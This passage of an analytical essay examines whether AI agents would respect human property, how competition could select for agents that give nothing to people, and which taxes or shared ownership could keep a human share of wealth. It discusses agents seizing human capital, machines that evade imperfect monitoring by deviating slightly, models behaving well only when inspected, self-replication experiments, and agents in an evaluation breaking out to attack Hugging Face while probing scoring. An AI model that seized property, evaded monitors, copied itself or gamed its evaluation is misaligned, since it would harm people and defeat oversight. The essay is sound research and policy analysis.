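Hanson compared the risk that ems would refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital to the risk that short people would revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Many groups could take over by force if they could coordinate, but they rarely do. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they kill the tall, another group, such as blond people, might be next. Similarly, AI agents that trade with one another would rely on courts to enforce their contracts, so they might not want to show that a majority can cancel a minority's rights.

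The comparison is imperfect because height has no natural dividing line, and a short person therefore has reason to fear the next purge. The line between humans and software is much clearer, so agents could agree to seize only human property without putting their own at risk. They would have even less to fear if they shared the same goals or could verify one another's promises.

Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted ems to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. By this reasoning, the dual economy is dangerous because the AI side needs the human side less and less. Growiec and colleagues also think the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then take all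 physical capital and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero.

Hanson's advice also conflicts with the simplest way to preserve the human share of wealth, which is to forbid AI agents to own anything. He thought it especially unwise to treat ems as property or tax them heavily, and in a footnote extended this to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. If agents have no such desire, owning them is no more dangerous than owning any other machine. If they do, people may have to choose between a large share that gives the agents a reason to revolt and a smaller one that the agents have some reason to respect.

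Losing capital would also be more dangerous than it is now. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but somebody who lives entirely on dividends could starve. Owners can also lose control of their property while still legally owning it. One critic of Davidson points out that Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter answered that kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of both, not gradually and unnoticed. If owners lost control in a similar way, they would at least see the attack on their property coming, although they might not be able to stop it.

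People's property might be safest while the economy is growing quickly, because the agents would gain so little by seizing it. If people own 3% of all capital, taking all of it would add about 3% to the agents' wealth. At a growth rate of 30% a year, the agents could earn that much in about six weeks without a fight. But once growth slows and the agents can no longer get more land and energy by building and exploring, they can gain more only by taking it from someone else.

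## Would competition select for agents that do nothing for people?

Whether AI agents would keep respecting human property depends partly on their aims, and competition could change which aims are common. If some agents spend part of their income on people while others put everything into growth, the second group could end up with most of the world's resources, even if no agent ever changed its aims.

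### What selection needs

Selection takes place in any population whose members differ, pass their differences on to their copies, and do better or worse because of them. It can work on software as well as on living things. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the fraction of an agent's income that it spends on people, and w is the factor by which its capital grows in one period. A bar or an E marks an average across all agents, weighted by their capital. Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its copies.

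The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if agents that spend more on people grow more slowly. The other term is positive if copies spend more on people than the agents they came from. Average spending on people can hold steady if such spending doesn't affect growth, or if somebody keeps correcting the copies to spend more.

### How quickly a small difference adds up

Suppose capital earns 20% a period. Type A spends 5% of its income on people, so its capital grows by 19%. Type B spends nothing on people and grows by 20%. If B starts with 1% of all capital, it reaches half after

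ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.19) ≈ 550 periods

This is about 550 years if a period is a year, and under eleven years if it is a week. No economy today grows by 20% a week, but one that doubled every month, as Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em*, would grow by about 17% a week.

The more type A spends on people, the sooner it loses its lead:

| Share of income type A spends on people | Growth of A's capital per period | Periods until B has half |
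|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 2,750 |
| 5% | 19% | 550 |
| 20% | 16% | 136 |
| 50% | 10% | 53 |

Selection is hard to notice at first. By Price's equation, average spending on people falls from 4.95% of income to 4.9496% in the first period. When B has half of all capital, the average falls about 25 times as fast. As with people's and agents' capital earlier, the starting shares matter much less than the difference in growth rates. Even if B began with a millionth of all capital, it would reach half in about 1,650 periods.

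But growth of 20% would run into energy limits long before 550 periods. If the return on capital dropped to 1%, giving up the same 5% of income would slow A's growth very little, and B would need about 9,300 periods to catch up.

Under Malthusian conditions, selection could be much faster. If agents earn just enough to replace their hardware, one that gives away 5% of its revenue can replace only 95% of its hardware. B would then catch up in about 90 hardware generations. So selection is strongest when agents have no surplus, and much weaker when they have income to spare, even if growth is slow.

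### What competition could remove

Hanson made the selection argument about ems in 1994. Human evolution is slow, so even the Hutterites, a religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century, would need many generations to outnumber everyone else. Ems multiply much faster, and a copy inherits the original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Hanson expected selection to favour the ems whose choices earn their lineage the highest long-term return.

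Ems that are too reluctant to copy themselves lose out. So do ems that copy themselves just because they like having copies around, since they become numerous for a while but poorer in the long run. Leisure can survive if it keeps workers productive, but raising children probably can't, because copying an adult is much quicker. Selection would also favour ems that don't mind death much. For example, an em might be able to make a copy that could earn a fortune but will most likely go broke and lose the computer it runs on. Hanson expected the winners to treat such a loss as no worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk.

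By this test, agents can keep working for people as long as people pay them. Selection acts against gifts and also against dividends, because a company that paid no dividends could reinvest the money. Human owners can prevent this only if they can insist on being paid.

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worried that agents that value humour, love, art and play could lose to agents that care only about efficiency, because they have less to spend on competing. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard software modules until none of them is conscious. In another, the minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work. He considered the reply that competition might keep rewarding art and play because they use up resources in a way that proves an individual's quality. But advanced minds may find ways to prove their quality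 that are duller or use fewer resources.

*Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's notes on the middle of Bostrom's chapter 11, summarises a later version of this argument. If consciousness isn't the most effective way to earn a wage, Earth might end up with an advanced civilisation and nobody to benefit from it. Good things that evolved under past conditions may not survive new ones. The argument about consciousness is the more speculative part, because nobody knows whether being conscious puts an agent at a disadvantage. If intelligence brings consciousness with it and there is no disadvantage, selection wouldn't remove it.

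*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armed forces build. Hendrycks expects competition between these organisations to produce agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He argues that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, and that the same could be true of AI. To counteract this, he suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

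A more common argument for worrying about AI is that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The argument from selection doesn't depend on these assumptions, because selection can spread selfish behaviour even among systems with very little intelligence.

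### A market in self-copying machines

Markets normally punish waste, so they might also punish machines that make too many copies of themselves. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes tested this in a formal model. In Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, production needs hardware, H, and electricity, which is in fixed supply. Hardware wears out after one period, and people consume whatever is left after replacing it:

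C = F(H, 1) − H

Each machine's software first makes h new machines, loaded with copies of itself, and then uses any remaining output to make goods for people. Firms can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

For example, let F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E), with E fixed at 1. With one unit of hardware, output is 2. Half of this replaces the hardware and people consume the other half, which is the most they can consume while keeping the hardware stock constant. With three units of hardware, output is 3, all of it goes into replacing the hardware, and people get nothing.

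If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of any machine that makes more than one copy of itself can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to give it enough electricity to make the extra copies, so it can't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, a machine that makes 1.01 copies gets as much electricity as the others and outgrows them, and the only stable outcome is one in which people get nothing.

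Ely and Szentes prove that almost perfect information leads to the same outcome. Suppose buyers can see how many copies a machine has made, with an error of at most a. They can safely reject any reading above 1 + a, since no normal machine could have produced it. A machine that makes h copies still spreads if

h × G(1 + a − h) > 1

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The trick is to deviate only slightly. If the largest errors are also the rarest, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the advantage from extra copies.

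Suppose buyers' readings are off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer, and buyers scrap every machine they detect. They detect 12.5% of machines that make 1.05 copies, so a line of these machines dies out. They detect only 0.5% of machines that make 1.01 copies, so a line of these grows by about 0.5% per generation and would go from 1% of all machines to half in about 930 generations. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing deviation would need about 92,000 generations to do the same.

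Better monitoring therefore delays the bad outcome a great deal in this model, but never makes the good outcome stable. The proof also depends on the probability of an error falling smoothly to zero at the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting a machine that made 1.01 copies, so they could wipe out its line.

A more practical objection is that AI companies today load every copy from a master file, so a fault that develops in one running copy doesn't spread to the others. In the model, machines instead load their own software onto the machines they build.

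### Exact copying

A developer can check that a copy of an agent's file matches the original exactly. If the agent's goals are also protected against later changes, its descendants never vary, so selection cannot favor some of them over others.

But exact copying doesn't remove differences that already exist. In the example with types A and B, B takes over even though every copy is perfect. Perfect copying prevents a population of type A from producing a type B by accident, but it also preserves any type B that a company builds on purpose.

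Copies also stop being identical if they learn from their work. Hanson expected ems' values to drift as they aged, and thought a member of a million-copy family would try harder to differ in some way. An owner can prevent this drift by resetting every copy to the master version each morning, but then loses what the copies learned the day before. A rival that keeps and copies its best performers gets better workers, but it also copies any changes in their aims.

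Such changes could build up quickly. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, these systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired during use, which animals generally can't do. They could also improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. Developers could therefore protect an AI's goals from change, but every developer would have to want to, and some would give up useful learning by doing so.

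### Competing now and spending later

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have argued that selection need not favour selfish goals. An agent that wants to help people in the distant future has good reason to save everything now. If type A in the example delays its spending, its capital also grows by 20% and it keeps its 99% share. Waiting ten periods multiplies what it can eventually spend by about six. Selection then favours agents that delay spending, whatever they plan to spend it on.

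In a 2012 blog post, Shulman applied this to space. A civilisation that wanted happy inhabitants could settle distant star systems first and use their resources for wellbeing afterwards, so it would spread almost as fast as one that cared only about spreading.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eliminate every goal except growth. It is strongest if the race ends with secure property rights, because an agent can then spend its savings without a rival taking them. Even if the race has no clear end, an agent gives up less growth by spending once returns on capital are low, as the 9,300 periods in the earlier example suggest.

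The prospect of help later is much less reassuring for people who need food and housing now. An agent might plan to help humanity in 500 years, but the people it ignores could be dead by then, and they might have left no descendants to help. If competition continues indefinitely, the agent may never reach the right time to start spending.

Patience also preserves whatever mixture of goals agents start with. If agents that care about people own only 1% of capital, patience keeps their share at 1%. Until the spending begins, an agent that is saving for people behaves like one that doesn't care about them. Developers would find it hard to check which kind they had built, or whether the goal of helping people had survived several rounds of retraining.

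### Domesticated agents

Dogs have evolved under human control for thousands of years without becoming more selfish, because breeders select against aggression. An article on Human Progress defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control, and a feral animal as one that has escaped this control. House cats are only partly domesticated by that definition.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich used this comparison to answer Hendrycks. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

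Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But in *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn that breeding can go wrong too. Developers have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They may also have to choose between a more useful system and a more controllable one.

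Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what people want to see and behave that way only while being inspected.

Boudry also argues that AI deception differs from deception in nature. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because the eyes fool predators. He says that whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no such effect on its future copies. This is true of a single conversation, but companies keep and imitate the models that sell best. A model that misled its users into rating it highly could have more successors than an honest one.

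The biggest gap in the domestication argument is that a docile agent obeys its owner, who may not care about anyone else. An agent that follows its owner's instructions perfectly and reinvests all the profit is a type B, even though it isn't selfish. Domestication could therefore produce obedient agents that do nothing for most people. If companies run by AI agents became the main buyers of other agents, human preferences would also have less effect on which agents got copied.

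Governments can also do some of the selecting. In the example with types A and B, type B can't spread from a small start if regulators find and convert more than one in every 120 of its agents each period. That is a modest target if a period is a year, but if it is a week, they have to convert about 35% of type B's agents every year. The required share per period is small because A's spending on people slows its growth so little. If A spent half its income on people, regulators would have to convert one in twelve each period.

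Regulators would first need to recognise type B and know which systems can evolve at all. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a risk assessment for evolvability that examines both the model and the whole system around it. Evolvability may also matter sooner than human-level intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may be the more critical milestone.

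Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete central control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects that domesticated AI would hunt down any that escaped. He also takes comfort that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and escaped agents would have the same reason for restraint only if they depended on people, for example for repairs or electricity. Boudry himself points out in Quillette that pests are hard to get rid of and that smallpox is the only human disease anyone has eradicated.

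### What agent populations have done so far

AI companies control how many copies of their models run, so today's agents are in a breeder scenario. Researchers have begun to test whether agents could escape it.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. In the 2025 experiments, by Pan and colleagues, 11 of the 32 systems tested copied themselves. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same year, separately tests the skills needed for replication. The best model then available succeeded at many of them but had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. Later models are considerably more capable, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

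It is much easier for an agent to copy itself once than to sustain a population of copies. An escaped agent needs computer time to keep running, which it has to steal or buy with money it earns. Every copy also uses electricity and may attract attention.

Agents already work in large groups. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

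The agents escaped control for a while, and one commenter on Boudry's essay took the incident as clear evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI could collapse. But METR's account doesn't describe a population in which successful agents passed their traits on to copies. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. This supports Müller and colleagues' concern about breeding, since agents that learn how developers will judge them can show those developers what the developers want to see.

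A few experiments have measured selection directly. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with copies of a self-reproducing program of 80 instructions and allowed occasional errors. Programs of only 45 instructions soon evolved that reproduced by using the copying code of neighbouring programs. So selection can produce freeloaders from very simple software without anyone designing them.

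Language-model agents don't always evolve to be selfish. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give resources to each other, and the recipient got twice what the giver gave up. The top-scoring half of each generation survived, and new agents could draw on the survivors' strategies. Groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and scored much higher than groups built on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

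The experiment shows that selection can reward generosity among agents that deal with one another repeatedly. It provides little evidence about generosity towards people, who took no part in the game and had nothing to give back. Chiu and colleagues' simulated freelance market had paying clients, but its agents didn't reproduce. Neither experiment tested whether agents that spend money on people are outcompeted by agents that don't.

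### Would life at running cost be bad for the agents?

If AI agents can have good or bad lives, a world with few resources for people might still be good for its inhabitants. Hanson argued in 1994 that ems who copied themselves heavily would be poorer but no worse off by their own standards. They would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents choose to have children despite the expense.

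A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that consent to copying may do little to protect the copies. An egoist might agree to almost any terms for its copy, because the copy will be somebody else. The copy, also an egoist, would then have to live under those terms.

In the same discussion, Hanson rejected the comparison between low pay and slavery. He said poor ems might work long hours, but they needn't suffer hunger, cold, sickness or pain, and their virtual surroundings could look luxurious. Another reader objected that ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who cared only about work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious. His answer is plausible if attractive scenery needs far less computing power than the mind that enjoys it.

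Bostrom is less sure that the agents would be happy. Employers would select minds that like working, and happiness may make a mind more productive, so competition might preserve it. But if anxious minds work harder, competition would spread anxiety instead. Bostrom also describes switching off a short-lived copy as, in a sense, killing a person. An em with the attitude to death that Hanson predicts would see it as losing an afternoon's memories.

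The size of the population matters as well. Suppose the same computers could run a thousand minds with a welfare of 50 each, or a million with a welfare of 1 each. The larger population has twenty times the total welfare but a fiftieth as much per mind. Philosophers disagree about which population is better. If the agents aren't conscious, neither population has any welfare.

Hanson advises people who dislike the sound of this future to study its inhabitants' lives in detail before disowning them. He notes that foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial society. This is a fair warning against dismissing unfamiliar lives, but observers can take the agents' point of view only if the agents have one.

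One reader proposed protecting the agents by treating each family of copies as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income however many members it had. Each family would then have to support its own copies, and could stay rich by limiting their number. Other readers replied that somebody powerful would have to protect the small families from more competitive ones. Even with that protection, most minds would probably live in families that had chosen to make more copies at the expense of each copy's comfort.

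## Could taxes or shared ownership restore the human share?

Governments can tax what AI earns, or own some of the capital themselves, and pass the money on to everyone. They don't have to rely on gifts, which matters because competition might favour agents and owners that give nothing away.

If a few people own nearly everything, such a tax moves income between people without changing the human share. If AI agents own capital too, taxing them raises the human share. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use to compare policies, an AI system that keeps its own earnings has the same effect on a country's residents as a foreign owner.

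### Why redistribution looks affordable

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $98 trillion. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, so the payments would take 84% of it. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, they would take 8.4%. Output would grow tenfold in about fourteen years at 18% a year, the growth rate in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

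These payments would prevent a great deal of poverty, but they wouldn't restore the human share. People with no other income would receive 8.4% of the total. To receive half, they would each need about $71,000 a year.

Most taxes discourage what they tax, but a tax on a fixed factor, such as land, doesn't. Suppose a plot of land rents for $1,000 a month and the government takes $800. The owner still does better by renting it out than by leaving it empty. Tenants won't pay more than before, and the amount of land doesn't change.

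In Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for compensating workers, an additional machine earns what it adds to output. It also lowers wages, but the owners of land and capital gain what existing workers lose. If a fixed factor such as land limits growth, its owners eventually collect all these gains. A government can tax the gains to compensate the workers without shrinking the economy.

The same holds for machines and buildings that already exist when AI suddenly makes them more valuable, since a tax can't undo their construction. But tax officials would have to distinguish old capital from new, and investors who expected another such tax would build less.

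Korinek and Stiglitz also defend redistribution as a kind of insurance. People who didn't know whether they would be workers or inventors would want to insure against losing their wages to a machine. Nobody could buy such a policy, because an insurer would have had to write it generations ago, before anyone had a clear idea of AI. If redistribution turns out to be too wasteful to compensate those who lose out, they have good reason to oppose the technology.

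How wasteful a tax is depends partly on who pays it. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have worked or invested much less if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. This is plausible for founders who make enormous fortunes, but less plausible for an investor in data centres, who expects a modest return and can put the money elsewhere.

A land tax alone wouldn't raise enough at first. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so taxing away all of that income would provide at most $710 a person today and $7,100 after tenfold growth. But if agents multiply until land is the main scarce resource, landowners' share of income rises. In the earlier example of people and machines on one unit of land, it was half. A land tax would therefore raise the most money under Malthusian conditions, when people would need it most.

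### Which taxes would still raise money?

A tax on wages raises almost nothing once the labour share is close to zero. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a tax on AI services, such as a percentage of the price of each token, would stop working too, though it looks like the natural replacement.

The reason is the bottleneck mentioned earlier: once AI can do all the work, their model gives nearly all income to the owners of machines. A simple version is

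Y = 2KS/(K + S)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and S is the amount of thinking that AI does. Capital's share of income is then S/(K + S). The table keeps capital at 1 while thinking becomes more plentiful:

| Amount of thinking | Output | Capital's share of income | Revenue from a 20% tax on capital income | Revenue from a 20% tax on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
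| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.036 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.39 | 0.004 |

Revenue from the tax on AI services falls even though AI does far more work, because the price of that work falls faster than its quantity rises. In the short run, the tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, since very few people own AI companies.

This result depends on software being plentiful and hardware scarce. Growiec and colleagues assume that owners can quickly copy AI onto any suitable machine, and that their prices roughly follow what the software adds to output. A company with the only system able to do a job could keep charging far more than its costs, so there would still be profits to tax. A fixed tax per token, rather than a percentage, would also raise more money as usage grew. But it would make AI more expensive to use, and companies could respond by packing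 more work into each token.

Hardware may not stay scarce either. If factories could build robots faster than anyone could supply electricity for them, income would move from robot owners to energy producers, for the same reason that it moved from software to hardware. The model leaves out land and energy, but Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on them to work much like a capital tax in the long run. A tax on machines, land and energy together is therefore safer than a tax on only one of them.

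| Policy | What it reaches when wages are near zero | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI services | The income of AI software | Revenue shrinks if software is plentiful |
| Tax on capital, chips and robots | Nearly all income in the model | Owners can invest less or move abroad |
| Tax on land | Rent, now a small part of income | Land is hard to value apart from its buildings |
| Tax on energy | Spending on power | More efficient computers pay less |
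| Tax on consumption | What people spend | Misses output that AI agents reinvest |
| Public ownership of shares | Profits, through dividends | Somebody has to give up the shares |

Energy taxes have a practical advantage because electricity meters already exist. But they also raise household bills, so people would gain only if the government returned enough of the money to them.

### While people still earn wages

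Governments have more to tax before wages disappear. According to Growiec and colleagues, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives consumption taxes the main role while the labour share is falling. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalise saving. With a 25% tax on purchases, $100 buys goods priced at $80 before tax. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 10% can buy goods priced at $88, which is still 10% more. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5%.

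Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. An agent that reinvests everything never pays the tax. In the extreme case, only people would pay it, so returning the revenue to them wouldn't raise the human share.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some workers but needs others, such as engineers, to build it. The engineers' wages grow faster than output, so the government taxes the engineers and pays the workers whose wages have fallen. How the tax should change as AI improves depends on the government's goal. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two equally large groups that each earned 100 before AI.

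| Stage | Wage of replaced workers | Wage of engineers | Tax on engineers that restores the others to 100 | Tax on engineers that gives both groups the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95 | 110 | 5% | 7% |
| Middle | 60 | 200 | 20% | 35% |
| Late | 30 | 1,000 | 7% | 49% |

The tax needed to restore the old standard of living rises at first, then falls once the engineers are so rich that a small part of their pay is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

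Jackson and Kanik find that if a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the replaced workers, but later more than enough. All of these results depend on AI needing human engineers. If AI could build its own successors, the government would have no engineers' wages to tax.

### Income or ownership?

A universal basic income (UBI) regularly pays every person the same amount, without conditions. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person an equal holding of income-earning assets. The same profits can pay for either, but a UBI has to pass through the government's budget every year.

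A universal basic income fixed at $12,000 would equal 84% of today's average income per person, but only 8.4% of the average after incomes grew tenfold. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend linking it to total capital income. They expect owners of capital to lobby against this, since every increase would come out of their profits. With universal basic capital, dividends grow with the economy without a new vote, although a later government could still confiscate the shares.

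A public fund would need to own a large share of capital, but not most of it. Suppose capital receives nearly all income, earns 20% a year and grows by 10% a year. The fund would then have to reinvest half its earnings to keep its share. To pay everyone $12,000 a year after tenfold growth, it would need to own about 17% of all capital.

Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal from Garman's *Universal Basic Capital* (2025) that would require large companies to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would then issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Korinek and Lockwood favour spreading ownership of AI companies widely, arguing that this would insure people against uncertainty about how AI develops. The shares should be worth a lot if AI replaces workers, and if AI disappoints, people will still have their wages even though the shares may be worth little.

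A government that buys shares at the market price gets only part of this benefit, because the price already includes the profits investors expect. It gains only if profits from AI exceed those expectations. Taking the shares without paying for them costs the public nothing at first, but it is a tax on existing owners, and founders who expect it to happen again may start fewer companies.

Growiec and colleagues also insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. Otherwise those who needed cash would sell early, and ownership would become concentrated again. The ban would also have to cover loans against future dividends, which amount to much the same thing as a sale. But then somebody with a sick child couldn't raise money from what might be their only asset.

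Everyone would receive the same capital income if all capital were owned equally, or if the government taxed capital income at 100% and divided the revenue equally. Under the tax, however, owners would have no financial reason to maintain their machines or report their profits honestly. Growiec and colleagues suspect that high capital taxes in general create worse incentives than shared ownership.

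Broad ownership may not be enough by itself. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) compares two simulated economies. In one, automation mainly hits low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners, and households consume less than they would without automation. In the other, productivity gains are stronger and ownership is broader, and households consume more than they would without automation. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. Several conditions differ between the two economies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ownership.

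### Taxing or limiting copies

If the problem is that agents multiply, a government could tax each copy. Hanson recommended in 1994 that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax brain emulations and their copies rather than ban them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations.

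The worked example with land shows what a copy tax does. A machine does the work of four people and needs one unit of output to run, and a person needs one unit to live. Suppose that the human population stays at 1 and people own all the land, but some have none. Owners add machines until

2/√L = 1 + t

where L is total labour, measured in people, and t is the tax on each machine. Incomes per person are then:

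| | Wage | Payment from the tax | Average rent after tax | Average total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Tax of 0.25 per machine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Tax of 16% on rent | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

A person without land gets an income of 0.41 under either the copy tax or the rent tax, but landowners keep more under the rent tax. The copy tax shrinks the economy by keeping out useful machines, and it can't raise a landless person's income above 0.5, the wage without any machines. A 75% rent tax would raise that income to 1, enough to live on.

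If the aim is to support people, taxing land works better than taxing copies. A copy tax makes more sense if the government also wants fewer agents, for example because it fears what they might do.

A cap on the number of copies has similar effects, and it can also raise money if the government sells the permits. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026), discussed by Growiec and colleagues, proposes that countries cap the production of computers and robots and restrict AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and the revenue would pay for a "Citizen's Dividend".

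Suppose a cap allows a billion agents, each working 5,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work costs $2 in hardware, but customers will pay $6 because there are so few agents. Competing companies would pay up to $4 an hour for permits. That comes to $20 trillion a year, or about $2,400 for every person. Without the permits, this money would go to the owners of the scarce computers. If the cap were set too high, permits would raise nothing because agents would be plentiful anyway.

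If the agents have interests of their own, these policies are harder to justify. Hanson remarks in a footnote that a tax on emulations would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts separately. A copy that earns barely enough to run would support a human who owns property. But if copies already earn that little, the tax can't lower their after-tax pay for long. It mostly reduces the number of copies, and landowners and customers bear much of the cost.

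### Keeping land and energy in human hands

Land protects its owners from rising prices only while they keep it, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell land and other scarce resources to AI entities. They compare the result to a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

People would probably be tempted to sell their land to AI agents, because agents may be more patient and may earn higher returns on the same resources. Each sale could make sense for the seller, who gets a high price, but the seller's descendants would live in a world where humans own less land.

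A ban on selling land to AIs wouldn't by itself stop long leases, or purchases by a human who secretly acts for an AI. Short leases needn't be a problem, since people keep collecting the rent and can take the land back. The ban also doesn't help people who own no land.

Energy needs a different rule because it is used up. Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to a flow of energy, or an equivalent income that a government regularly adjusts as prices change. The average person now uses about 1,800 watts, which costs roughly $800 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price rose tenfold, the same energy would cost $8,000, two-thirds of a $12,000 basic income. Someone with a permanent right to 1,800 watts could keep using the same amount, or sell part of each year's supply at the higher price.

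### A trillion claimants

All these calculations divide the money only among people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would happen if digital minds had at least as strong a claim to it as people do. If a trillion digital minds and 8.2 billion people equally shared ten times today's world output, each would get about $1,160 a year. Many people couldn't live on that, but a digital mind might need much less.

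Equal payments would also encourage copying. If a mind costs $100 a year to run, whoever controls its $1,160 payment can spend the remaining $1,060 on making more minds. The population could grow until 11.7 trillion claimants received $100 each. Dividing the money by need would be even worse for people, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to prevent this: favour humans over digital minds with equal moral status, or limit how fast digital minds can reproduce. They argue that limits needn't be discriminatory, because societies would also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Prospective parents might need a permit, or have to post a bond large enough to support the child. At a return of 5%, a $2,000 bond would indefinitely support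 a digital mind that costs $100 a year to run.

A bond deals with the cost of new minds, but if each new mind also had an equal claim to the general payment, copying would still reduce what everyone receives. To prevent this, the rule would have to make whoever creates a mind responsible for its income, or have copies share their original's payment.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal safety net would need such limits soon after digital minds appear. Human populations grow slowly enough to delay the problem for a very long time.

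As a compromise between humans and digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to the minds that gain the most from them and 0.01% to humans. Humans might still be extremely rich, because the economy could become many orders of magnitude larger. But after tenfold growth, 0.01% of output would be only $14 a year for each person. Output would have to grow ten-thousandfold for that share to match today's average income.

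In the 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively mention a larger minimum, under which existing humanity would control perhaps 10% of accessible resources and wealth. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would be about $14,300 a person, the same as today's average. The larger minimum looks much safer for a world that has only begun to grow.

If AI agents have no interests of their own, they have no claim to an income and none of these minimums matters. But a government might have to decide whether to grant the minimums before anyone knows if the agents have interests. By then there could be too many agents to support, and deleting them might be a terrible wrong.

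### Capital that moves and copies that hide

A government can only tax investments within its reach, and investors can build data centres in other countries. Suppose data centres earn 20% a year, and one country taxes half of this while its neighbour taxes a tenth. Investors keep 10% in the first country and 18% in the second. They would build in the first only if the pre-tax return there rose to 36%, which is unlikely if customers can buy AI services from across the border.

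A finished data centre can't easily be moved, but its owners can build the next one elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues therefore think a UBI funded by capital taxes would probably need international coordination, and that without it companies would shift profits to tax havens. Land is much safer to tax because it can't be moved.

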